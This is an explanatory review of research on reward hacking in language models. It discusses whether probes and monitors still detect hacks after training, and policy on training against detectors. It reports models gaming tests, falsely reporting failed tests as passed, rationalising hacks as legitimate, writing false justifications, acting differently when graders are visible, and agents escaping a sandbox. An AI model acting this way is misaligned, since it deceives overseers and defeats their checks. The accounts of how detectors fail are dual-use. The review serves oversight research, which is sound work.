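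The language-model experiments show no clear case of erasure. In the number-puzzle experiment, the attached score was a penalty on an activation, so training could in principle have lowered it by erasing the signal. But linear probes refitted after training did about as well as the original had before training. That run was short and penalised a fixed direction, whereas in the bird network, where erasure did occur, the researchers kept updating the direction. A longer run with an updated direction might end differently.

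Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Breaking Bad* on what would happen to hacking if the signal disappeared. They had three models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, such as tuning a piano or recovering a corrupted backup. None of the stories involved hacking. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story as a "going badly" direction. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and it cheated in 97 per cent of runs.

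Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction from the activations cut cheating to 39 per cent. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. A model that can't register failure has little reason to cheat, so losing this kind of information could well end the hacking too. However, this was a crude intervention on a model that had already been trained. It also lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems by almost 6 points. Training might remove the information more gradually and leave the habit of cheating in place.

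### When a model treats its own hack as legitimate

A model can rationalise a hack without losing any information. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, some models presented their hacks as legitimate code or even as a safeguard against reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks that models justified this way in their reasoning.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt forbids hacks | Prompt calls hacks misaligned |
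|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.7 | 21.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The smaller Qwen stands out because it almost never disguised a hack under the neutral prompt, but disguised most of them when the prompt said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack. The researchers gave the latter version the six multiple-choice questions described earlier, and it still recognised the hacks as hacks.

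Each question required choosing whether the code was a reward hack or a legitimate technique. Four questions were about a hack that ends the test run before anything is checked, and two of these also asked whether using the hack would comply with an instruction not to hack. The other two hacks had one question each. If training had destroyed the knowledge, the answers should have moved towards guessing, which is right half the time, or towards the wrong option.

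The model's answers did change on a separate set of open questions. In one version, Hu and colleagues asked about a submission in general. In a second, they asked the model to imagine that it was considering the same code for its own solution, and in a third, they put the warning about misaligned AIs before the question about the model's own solution. They asked each question in three wordings and sampled eight answers to each, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the reasoning. The model described the hack as a way of preventing reward hacking when asked about its own solution, but not when asked about a submission in general. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency, especially for the hack that ends the test run early.

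Lost knowledge doesn't explain this pattern well, because a model that had forgotten what the hack does should get both kinds of question wrong. The model seems to have the knowledge but not use it when judging its own code. The test covers only one model, though, and most of the forced-choice questions concern a single hack. Also, 48 samples of one question are much weaker evidence than 48 different questions.

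The supposed rationalisation may instead be a habit of wording. If a phrase about preventing hacks often came before a successful hack, training reinforced the phrase along with the hack. The model may then repeat the phrase when asked about its own solution, because that question resembles the training task more than a general question does. In that case, the activations need not represent a belief that the hack is legitimate. The researchers didn't examine the activations while the model answered, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

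The gap between judging oneself and judging others isn't unique to this model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that language models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves than when it isn't attributed to anyone. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for those written by another model or a person. Beigi and colleagues' evidence that the distinction persists comes from measuring how often a model acknowledged that hacks were wrong in a fixed set of stored programs, and a model may be more honest about those than about a hack it has just written.

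### Why a probe for cheating might stay silent

A probe fitted on hacks that a model acknowledges as cheating may miss hacks that the model treats as legitimate. Suppose the probe separates acknowledged hacks from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.95, but does no better than chance on the other kind. If 60 per cent of hacks are of the second kind, the overall AUROC is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. This mediocre score would hide the fact that the probe works very well on some hacks and not at all on the rest. The sorting example from Beigi's team suggests how this might happen during training, since the same hack went from a supposedly correct answer to an acknowledged cheat.

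The nearest evidence for such a silent signal comes from Gemma-4-31B in *Breaking Bad*. On a coding task with contradictory tests, the model's score on the "going badly" direction rose before it cheated. Adding the direction raised cheating from 42 to 56 per cent, and subtracting it lowered cheating to as little as 20 per cent. The researchers also tried a business task in which the agent's work is repeatedly rejected and it can copy a competitor's finished version. On this task, the score rose little before Gemma copied the work, and steering had no effect. The instructions were ambiguous about whether the agent could open the competitor's file, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it saw this as wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction drives cheating only when a model knowingly does something forbidden.

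That is plausible, but most of the copying happened after at most one rejection, so little had gone wrong yet. The direction also measures trouble with the task, and a separate signal for rule-breaking might have behaved differently. And if the instructions can reasonably be read as permitting the copying, a cheating detector that did not flag it would arguably be correct.

The result for Qwen is more worrying. When it edited the contradictory tests, its score on the direction peaked and then fell to 0.8 per cent of the size of its activations, close to the level on solvable tasks. In runs where it kept failing honestly, the score stayed at 5.6 per cent. By the end of a run, a successful hack therefore looked like a solved task on this direction. The direction evidently tracks whether the submission passes the grader rather than whether the task was completed, so a developer who used it to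 measure success would mistake the hack for a solution, as the grader does.

### Hacking from habit

Hacking could become a habit, because a model gains nothing by judging its own work if one hack always passes and no detector flags it. Some of the models trained by Hu and colleagues came close to this situation. In the runs where the prompt described the hacks, almost all passing answers were hacks, mostly of a single type, and the rate of genuine solutions stayed near zero. A model in that position could write the same few lines for every problem without checking whether they solve it.

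Psychologists have a standard test for telling habits from deliberate actions in animals. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward worthless, and then check whether the animal keeps working before further trials can teach it to stop. An equivalent test for a hacking model would be to tell it, without any further training, that the grader now blocks its usual hack. A model that compares the grader with the task should switch to an honest attempt or a different hack, while a model acting from habit should keep trying the usual one. No one appears to have published such an experiment on models trained to hack.

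The closest behavioural result is in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which describes games with planted opportunities to cheat. In one experiment, models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Models often needed several games to discover the hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. The paper calls hacking "addictive", but the experiment can't distinguish a habit from a sensible decision. The models' weights didn't change between games, and a model that remembers an easy way to win has a good reason to use it again.

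Other results are evidence against habit, at least in some models. In Qwen, the "going badly" score rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent over the ten turns before a hack, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in runs without one. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. If hacking were an automatic response to coding tasks, it shouldn't depend on a build-up of failures. Gemma showed a weaker version of the pattern on the contradictory tests. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the score was high throughout the cheating runs and equally high in honest failures, so it gives little evidence about what triggers the hack. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also didn't train any of these models on a hackable grader, where a habit would be most likely to form.

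Those who hold that the knowledge persists can point to Beigi and colleagues, who did train a model this way. They measured the share of stored hacks for which the model could explain correctness, the grader and the exploit. This share passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking became sustained. Hacking could still have become a habit later, since people learn many skills deliberately and then perform them without thinking. But if that knowledge had faded as hacking became routine, the share should have dropped late in training, and it levelled off at about 0.77. The share could drop, as it did when the reward was random.

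The reply is strongest for the model Beigi and colleagues studied, because removing their three directions reduced hacking, which suggests that the hacks depended on something related to those judgements. But if the hack rate before the intervention was close to its level at the end of training, more than half of the hacking survived. Some of what remained could be habit, or it could depend on related information that the three directions missed. Their model also never hacked on every task, so it still had some reason to choose between hacking and completing the task. Habit remains most plausible in models like Hu's, where one hack worked almost everywhere, and nobody has tried a comparable intervention on those.

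### What each explanation predicts for a refitted probe

The predictions depend on how researchers label the examples for the new probe. Suppose they label hacks by R and R*, regardless of how the model represents them, and compare the hacks with genuine solutions.

| What happened to the distinction | Probe refitted on these labels | Probe for acknowledged cheating | Removing the refitted probe's direction |
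|---|---|---|---|
| The model still uses it | Accurate | Flags the hacks | Should reduce hacking |
| Erasure | Near chance at the affected layers, even if nonlinear | Silent | Should do little |
| Rationalisation | Accurate | Silent on hacks the model treats as legitimate | Unclear |
| Habit | Accurate once the model has written the hack | Probably silent | Should do little |

The refitted probe should fail only if the distinction has been erased. The text of a rationalised or habitual hack still differs from that of an honest solution, and a probe can detect that difference even if the model never compares the program with the task. High accuracy is therefore evidence against erasure, but it doesn't show which of the other three cases is true.

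A better test would hold the code fixed and change whether it solves the task. For example, a two-entry lookup is a complete solution if the function can only receive one of two lists, but a hack if it can receive any list. A model that compares its program with the task should represent the two cases differently, while a probe that has only learned to recognize lookups would flag both as hacks.

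## What a detector reading can prove after training

Much of the disagreement about whether the distinction survives, moves or disappears comes from experiments that measured different things. In practice, a developer whose detector flags few of a newly trained model's answers has to decide what that proves.

### From flags to a hack rate

Suppose a share h of the model's answers are hacks. The detector flags a hack with probability d and any other answer with probability f. The share of answers it flags is then p = hd + (1 − h)f, so

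h = (p − f)/(d − f)

Suppose the detector flags 10 per cent of all answers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those that aren't hacks. If it catches 90 per cent of hacks, then h, the share of answers that are hacks, is 0.05/0.85, or about 6 per cent. If training has moved the model to hacks that the detector catches only 10 per cent of the time, h is 0.05/0.05, and every answer is a hack. The developer sees the same 10 per cent flag rate in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know d, the share of hacks the detector catches, for the hacks the model writes now, and can't work that out from the flags alone.

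Testing the detector before training doesn't provide it either. Zhou and Tao checked four detectors on the same 256 answers, taken from late in a training run that used no detector. Half were hacks and half had passed every test. A linear probe and two penalties on early commitment passed the check. A language model that judged the text did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.505, and was dropped. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times with each remaining detector, and used tests kept out of training to measure hacking in 128 final answers per run.

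| Detector used in training | AUROC before training | Score at the end of training | Hack rate in the three runs, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.775 | About 0.000000001 | 95.3, 96.9, 96.1 |
| Early commitment, measured at five points | 0.751 | Median of 0 | 15.6, 93.8, 88.3 |
| Early commitment, measured at one point | 0.732 | Median of 0 | 93.0, 13.3, 9.4 |

The median of zero doesn't distinguish the early-commitment runs that hacked heavily from the rest, and the averages don't help either. With the one-point penalty, the run that hacked most had the lowest average score, 0.020, while the other two averaged 0.127 and 0.154. A zero was also easy to reach, because the penalty only compared each answer with others in its group and had no target level. Three runs per detector are enough to show that both outcomes happen, but not how often. Even if one detector had failed in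 all three runs and another in none, a standard exact test would give a p-value of 0.1.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues probably explains why a check before training is such a poor guide. They built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Artificial detectors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and judges that had scored the same or higher before training. When errors are random, no kind of hack escapes detection more often than the others, so d does not change. A real detector repeatedly misses the same kinds of hack, and training can reinforce them.

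Adding a second detector may not help much, because detectors can share weaknesses. In three training runs against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate. Still, a developer would have been misled by treating a second judge's failure to flag a hack as independent evidence that there was none.

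A low detector reading can also mean that the model has stopped doing anything useful. Zhou and Tao discarded one early run because the model ended up passing no tests at all. With the heaviest graded penalty, 40 per cent of the runs by Wong and colleagues ended in wrong answers. A low hack rate therefore means little without the rate of honest success. In the three runs where Zhou and Tao found the least hacking, 70 to 79 per cent of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones. The models in these runs solved only 30 to 42 per cent of the problems, but Zhou and Tao read 90 of the failed answers and judged 88 to be real attempts at a general solution.

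In that study, only the hidden tests reliably identified which runs hacked heavily. But there were just two hidden tests per problem, and a long enough lookup could pass both. Jiang and colleagues used twelve per problem and still found 150 answers that took a shortcut and passed the hidden tests, though this is few compared with the roughly 20,800 shortcuts they collected on problems of that type. Developers can make hidden tests more reliable by adding more of them, as long as they keep them out of training.

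### A probe read in the wrong place

In the probe runs in the table, the score was already about a billionth at the first training step, so the low scores were not caused by the model learning to fool the detector.

In the check before training, Zhou and Tao read the probe at the end of the program. The training code instead appended a fixed question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and read the probe at the last token of the appended text, where it gave almost the same score to everything.

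The mistake also almost entirely switched off the penalty. A probe of this kind turns its weighted total t into a score q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A score of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a total of about −20.7, where the curve's slope, q(1 − q), is also about 10⁻⁹. Almost no gradient flowed through the score, even though it was attached. Sustained hacking began at steps 28, 49 and 58 in the three probe runs, and at step 54 in the run without a detector. These runs are therefore no evidence either way on whether models learn to evade probes.

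A developer could have caught this before training by running known hacks and known honest answers through the exact code that training would use, and checking that the scores differed. Logging the raw scores also helps. For the early-commitment runs, Zhou and Tao had kept only the penalties, which the code standardised within each group. These averaged between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run, so nobody could tell from the logs when or how far the underlying scores had fallen.

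The researchers later rescored the final answers of all ten models, applying the probe at the position where they had validated it. In the original check, hacks had averaged 0.80 and honest answers 0.46. In the three probe runs, the average score on the trained models' own activations was between 0.58 and 0.68, so the probe still responded clearly at that position. But across runs, the average score didn't track how often a model hacked. One model that hacked in 88 per cent of its answers averaged 0.25, and another that hacked in 16 per cent averaged 0.54.

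Zhou and Tao also ran the same answers through a frozen copy of the model they had fitted the probe on. The average probe scores were at most 0.25 for the three models that hacked least and at least 0.32 for the seven that hacked heavily. They describe the two groups' averages as overlapping, which is true for the trained models' activations but not for the frozen model's. The gap is narrow and comes from only ten models, so it would be unwise to base a threshold on it. The frozen model's activations also depend only on the text, so they can't reveal a judgement that the trained model makes but doesn't write down.

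### Whose hacks the probes read

To show convincingly that a model's activations reveal its hidden hacks, an experiment would need to probe the activations while the model writes its own hacks, after it has learned to avoid a penalty on its activations. Each of the main experiments lacks at least one of these conditions.

| Experiment | What the probe read | Penalty on the activations |
|---|---|---|
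| Fel and colleagues, number puzzles | Stored transcripts from the original model | Yes, but the trained model had almost stopped cheating |
| Beigi and colleagues | A question about a program from a fixed set | None |
| Jiang and colleagues, run with a text detector | The trained model's own answers, as it wrote them | None, because the penalty used only the text |
| Wong and colleagues | The trained model's own answers, as it wrote them | Yes, but the probe was fitted before this training |

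The refitted probes in the number-puzzle experiment show that the trained model still processes someone else's cheating differently from honest work. It may not process its own cheating the same way, particularly if it has come to treat its hacks as legitimate.

Beigi and colleagues read the model's activations while it answered a direct question about a program. The model may never compute the answer to that question while writing a program.

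The run by Jiang and colleagues comes closest, because their activation detector flagged hacks that the model had learned to write while being penalized by the text detector. The run doesn't show what would happen if the penalty had applied to the activations, and the share of hacks flagged is less informative without the false-alarm rate on honest answers from the same run.

Their other results show how early such a detector can react. They ran it on finished answers from the untrained model, stopping partway through the last turn. They computed the AUROC separately for each problem before averaging, so that recognising which problems are easy to cheat on wouldn't raise the detector's score.

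| Share of the last turn written | Problems with editable tests | Problems with read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 50 per cent | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 100 per cent | 0.981 | 0.997 |

On problems with read-only tests, the detector's signal starts weak and grows as the shortcut appears in the code. The detector therefore seems more likely to be recognising a hack in progress than reading a decision the model has already made. The high early scores on problems with editable tests are harder to interpret. The model had up to three turns, and the detector's input includes the earlier ones, in which the model may already have changed a test.

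In the missing experiment, a team would train a model against a probe on its own activations until hidden tests show that hacking has returned, refit the probe on hacks from some of those runs, and test it on hacks from the others. Teams could use the coding environment released by Wong and colleagues, in which most runs with a simple penalty end in hacking. However, refitting the probe would require labelled hacks from the trained model, which are hard to get.

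### Where the labels come from

Refitting a probe takes examples of both hacks and honest solutions, but a successful penalty leaves few hacks, and an unsuccessful one can leave almost no honest solutions. In five of the nine runs that Zhou and Tao trained with a detector, exactly one of the 128 final answers passed all the tests. Testing the refitted probe takes many examples too. For a developer to be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than one hack in a hundred, it must catch every one of about 300 known hacks. Even then, the result covers only hacks like those in the sample.

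Researchers usually get around the shortage by prompting a model to hack. Jiang and colleagues first told Qwen3-8B only that the tests were read-only, and got no shortcuts in 160 attempts. They then told it to pass "by any means necessary" and explained that a program which recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs counts as a success. The model then took a shortcut in about a fifth of its answers. But under that prompt, such a program arguably does what the user asked for, so a probe fitted on these answers may detect only that kind of program, and not cheating.

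They checked whether their detectors still worked when they removed the permission to take shortcuts. On the problems with read-only tests, shortcuts dropped to 37 in 4,000 attempts. With the threshold set to give 1 per cent false alarms on the main test data, the detectors caught 70 to 87 per cent of these shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4 per cent of the honest answers. On problems with editable tests, shortcuts were as common as before, and the detectors caught 76 to 96 per cent of them. So probes fitted on permitted shortcuts also detect unpermitted ones by the same model, but we can't tell from this result whether the probes recognise cheating or the form of the code.

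Detectors are less certain to transfer to hacks that a model learns in training. Zhou and Tao report that Li and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss hacking produced by reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a model to write short biographies, where the hack was to pad them with false facts. Their probe caught 68 per cent of the positive cases in its own training data, but only about 30 per cent of the hacks that emerged as the model trained. A probe does best on the examples it was fitted to, so some drop would occur on any new data, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than half.

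Even when a model produces many hacks, someone has to recognise them. Jiang and colleagues at first sent their judge, GPT-5.4, only answers that passed or changed the visible tests and weren't too short. When they later had it check many of the skipped answers, they found 8,413 more shortcuts that had been labelled honest, a quarter of the final total. The judge seems reliable on the answers it does check. A second model agreed with it on 95.9 per cent of 107,035 answers, and a human annotator, with help from a language model, agreed with the final labels on 97 per cent of 305 answers.

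A judge's labels are more likely to mislead after training against a text monitor, because the remaining hacks are the ones that look harmless in text. Suppose a model has written 100 hacks and 100 honest answers, and the judge labels 40 of the hacks as honest. One probe separates all the hacks from the honest answers. Another detects only the 60 hacks that the judge caught and scores the other 40 like honest answers.

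| Probe | AUROC on the judge's labels | True AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Detects every hack | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Detects only the hacks the judge can see | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A developer who trusted the judge's labels would choose the worse probe, because the better one is penalized for giving high scores to hacks that the judge labelled as honest.

Labels that don't depend on anyone reading the response avoid this. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. To label a response, they replaced that number with a wrong one. They labelled the response a hack if the model was right with the true hint but wrong with the false one, and honest if it was right both times. The label depends only on what the model does when the hint changes, so it isn't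 affected by how sincere the reasoning looks.

Such a test requires knowing the loophole in advance. It also requires something to swap, which a weak set of tests doesn't always contain. Jiang and colleagues come close with some problems where one visible test is deliberately written to expect a wrong value. An honest solution must fail that test, so a program that passes it can be identified as a hack without a judge.

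Wang and colleagues used these labels to test a detector that works differently from a probe. For each response, they calculated how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the response's reasoning more likely. They compressed the result to 1,024 numbers, called a "fingerprint", and sorted the fingerprints into two clusters. They then used a strong language model to identify which cluster contained the hacks, based on 16 examples from each.

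The language model can greatly overestimate how many examples are honest. In the coding task, it rated 94 to 100 per cent of the examples from one cluster as honest, depending on the training step, while the hint-swapping test put the honest share at 55 to 59 per cent. The error matters little for this method, because the language model only has to pick out the more honest of two clusters. It would matter a great deal if the model's verdicts were used as labels to refit a probe.

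They also compared the fingerprints with methods that read the activations directly. The table shows F1 scores on the mathematics task. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are right.

| Training step | Fingerprints | Clusters of activations | Linear classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
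| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues' own table casts doubt on their conclusion that a linear classifier can't detect this kind of hacking, which would count against refitted probes. If they clustered the activations in the same way as the fingerprints, each response was assigned to the nearer of two centres, which makes the boundary between the clusters flat. A linear rule that scores about 0.65 would therefore exist on those activations, and the classifier failed to find it even though it had labels. The cause may be how they trained the classifier or too few examples. The scores at step 20 are low because more than 90 per cent of responses were hacks by then and the clustering method favours groups of similar size.

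Nobody had trained these models against the fingerprints, so the scores carry the same caveat as any check before training.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

If the labels are good and a refitted probe detects the trained model's own hacks, the information that distinguishes them is in the model's activations, but the model may not be using it to decide what to write. Fel and colleagues treat the presence of information and its use as separate properties. They give the example of a model that must recognise harmful requests in order to refuse them, so its activations represent harm while its output contains none.

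The same applies to reward hacking. A model can represent the fact that a lookup would pass the grader and still not use one. Beigi and colleagues note that a model can use the ability they measured either to satisfy both the grader and the task or to exploit the gap between them. When they rewarded the true outcome, hacking almost stopped while the ability stayed high. A detector of that ability would have kept giving high readings after the hacking had mostly stopped. Like a low reading, then, a high reading doesn't prove whether a model is hacking.

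Ablation is the standard way to test for use. The experimenter removes a direction from the activations while the model works, and looks for a change in behaviour. If h is the list of activations and v the direction, Beigi and colleagues replace h with

h′ = h − α(v·h/‖v‖²)v

where α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes the component along v completely. If hacking falls, and falls more than it does with random directions, then something along v was contributing to it. No probe accuracy, however high, can establish that.

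If removing a coordinate doesn't reduce hacking, the model may still be using the information it carried, because the model could hold a second copy. For example, suppose two coordinates are both +1 when an honest attempt would fail and −1 when it would work, and the model hacks when their sum is positive. Removing the first coordinate halves the sum but never changes its sign, so the model makes the same choices.

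An accurate probe's direction can also be the wrong one to remove. The earlier probe subtracts a second coordinate from the first to cancel their shared noise, and a hack raises only the first coordinate, by 2. The probe's direction is (1, −1). Removing that direction changes the hack's contribution from (2, 0) to (1, 1). The probe now reads 1 − 1 = 0, but both coordinates still rise when the model hacks, and later layers can use either. An experimenter who saw the probe read 0 while hacking continued might conclude that the hacking never depended on the information. Removing the difference-of-means direction, here (1, 0), would have eliminated the signal.

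A fall in hacking after the direction is removed also has more than one possible explanation. The direction may carry something broader, such as attention to the tests, so removing it could make the model worse at satisfying a grader, whether by hacking or by completing the task. Beigi and colleagues observed more ordinary failures and fewer partly correct answers as side effects, which fits this explanation. Removal can also push activations to values that never occur naturally. If a component is usually 8 for honest answers and 10 for hacks, setting it to 0 puts the model in a state unlike either, and a change in behaviour could simply result from damage to the model.

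Swapping values is a cleaner intervention than deleting them. The two-entry lookup solves the task only if the function can receive no other lists. An experimenter could give the model the version of the task that allows any list, but set the component along the direction to the value it has when only two lists are possible. A model that bases its choice on this component should become more willing to submit the lookup. If the experimenter reverses the swap, the model should start writing a loop that the task doesn't require. If the choice follows the component in both swaps and the quality of the code stays the same, the model is using the distinction between passing and solving. The result would be most informative if the experimenter used a model that still hacks after training against a probe, and refitted the direction on that model's own answers.

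## Whether to train on detectors, and what can then be relied on

A developer with a good detector can use it to measure how often a model hacks, or add it to the reward so that the model hacks less. Using one detector for both is risky, because training then favours hacks the detector misses, so its later readings are weaker evidence of how often the model hacks. Some researchers and developers therefore want to keep detectors out of the reward. Others argue that measuring a hack does little good while it still earns full reward, because hacking may be hard to reverse by the time anyone acts.

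### Keeping detectors out of the reward

If a detector has no effect on the reward, the hacks it misses gain no advantage over the ones it catches. Its accuracy can still drift as the model changes, but the reward doesn't push it down. The developer can also respond to a flag by fixing the grader, which removes the reason to hack instead of just one way of doing it.

Such repairs can work well. In an early benchmark from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a team advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. A loophole let the model replace the function that checked its answers. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09 per cent of answers. After 200 training steps, it hacked on about 79 per cent of test problems. Copies trained with the loophole closed hacked on about 0 per cent, even though the loophole was open again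 during the test. But developers have to find every loophole. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of their grader's three weaknesses, the model came to use the third for most of its hacks.

OpenAI follows part of this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should produce before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI also recommends tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the tests. Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't fully protect it from training pressure, because penalties on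 outputs alone can spill over into the reasoning.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Developers can also break the rule about reasoning by accident. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the language models that scored answers could see the reasoning. OpenAI reported the mistake and found no sign that it had made the models harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Limited exposure evidently doesn't have to ruin a monitor, but a developer can train against a detector without knowing it, and would then trust the detector's readings too much.

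Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an OpenAI system in which probes look for patterns in a model's activations, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read full transcripts. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and alerts people who can intervene. Probes used only for this kind of monitoring put no direct training pressure on the model's activations.

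OpenAI tested the system by replaying records from July 2026, when its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. That's encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after the incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack.

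Even when a detector is kept out of the reward, using it to discard models can still select for hacks it misses. Suppose that of ten training runs, four produce honest models, five produce models whose hacks the detector catches, and one produces a model whose hacks it misses. If the developer discards the five flagged models, the share with undetected hacks rises from one in ten to one in five. This selection pressure is much weaker than that from a reward that scores tens of thousands of answers, and the developer can only choose among models that training has already produced. Still, the more runs a developer discards because the detector flagged them, the less reassuring it is when the next one passes.

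The same applies to measures of how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates this property, called monitorability, during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have since proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before their models pass set limits on capability, with the criteria for the first limit focused on monitorability. Such a rule would give developers a strong commercial reason not to spoil their detectors, but also a reason to choose whatever training methods score well on the chosen test of monitorability.

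### Detectors that are unspoiled but still poor

The case for keeping detectors out of the reward assumes that they are worth preserving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* supports this for text monitors, reporting that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. A more recent result suggests the opposite. In a simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

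The monitor saw the same record of actions with and without the reasoning, so it still had the evidence it had used to catch the violations. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, this looks like elicitation error rather than an information gap. Perhaps the monitor accepted justifications in the reasoning. The institute also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But a developer could easily repeat the comparison by running a monitor on known hacks with and without the reasoning.

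Exame also describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint in the question. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint. As in the coding experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, the reasoning did not reliably reveal the hack, even though the reward included no detector.

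Outsiders usually can't tell what a developer has included in the reward, so it is hard for them to verify a claim that a detector was kept out of it. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Another, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. OpenAI can request redactions in Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

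### Penalising hacks before they spread

OpenAI calls avoiding rewards for hacks the first line of defence, and there are good reasons to think delay is harmful. A group-relative reward can't bring back honest work once every answer in a group is a hack, and in the number-puzzle experiment by Fel and colleagues that took only ten updates. People may not be able to react in time. When an OpenAI model reached the internet during training in September 2026, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. Even that quick response would let a small run like the MATS team's, which took about three hours for 200 steps, complete about 20 steps. Frontier runs presumably take longer per step, which gives people more time, but an automatic penalty acts within the same step.

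Hacking may also spread to other tasks if it goes unpunished. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated on other benchmarks too. On alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

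The model had apparently learned to behave differently whenever a grader was visible, so the damage went well beyond the original tasks. This is a serious drawback of continuing to reward hacks, although Qi's team chose unusually bad environments. The experiment also doesn't show that a detector penalty would have prevented the damage. Removing or repairing the bad environments might have worked as well, and people who want to keep detectors out of the reward would recommend doing that.

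### How well penalties worked in the MATS benchmark

The MATS team tested penalties directly, with three runs for each setup. Whenever a detector flagged an answer, they subtracted an amount equal to the reward for a correct solution. With a detector that used the true labels, hacking stayed near 0 per cent. The model also became better at programming than copies trained without the loophole, which surprised the team.

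More realistic detectors often worked too. A linear probe on the activations, used as a detached score, classified only 80 per cent of answers correctly during training, yet hacking stayed at 0 per cent. No run produced more than three successful hacks among its roughly 51,000 answers. By contrast, a simulated detector with 90 per cent accuracy left an average hack rate of 15 per cent. The team suggested that the probe might be recognising an early stage of hacking.

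That may be true, but the whole difference depends on a single run. Hacking rose sharply in one of the three runs with the simulated detector, and one run at about 45 per cent is enough to produce an average of 15 per cent. In the longer runs by Wong and colleagues, simulated detectors did no worse than real ones, and most runs with a simple penalty ended in hacking. The MATS probe may have succeeded because training was shorter, or because the team had fitted the probe to answers to the same kind of problem.

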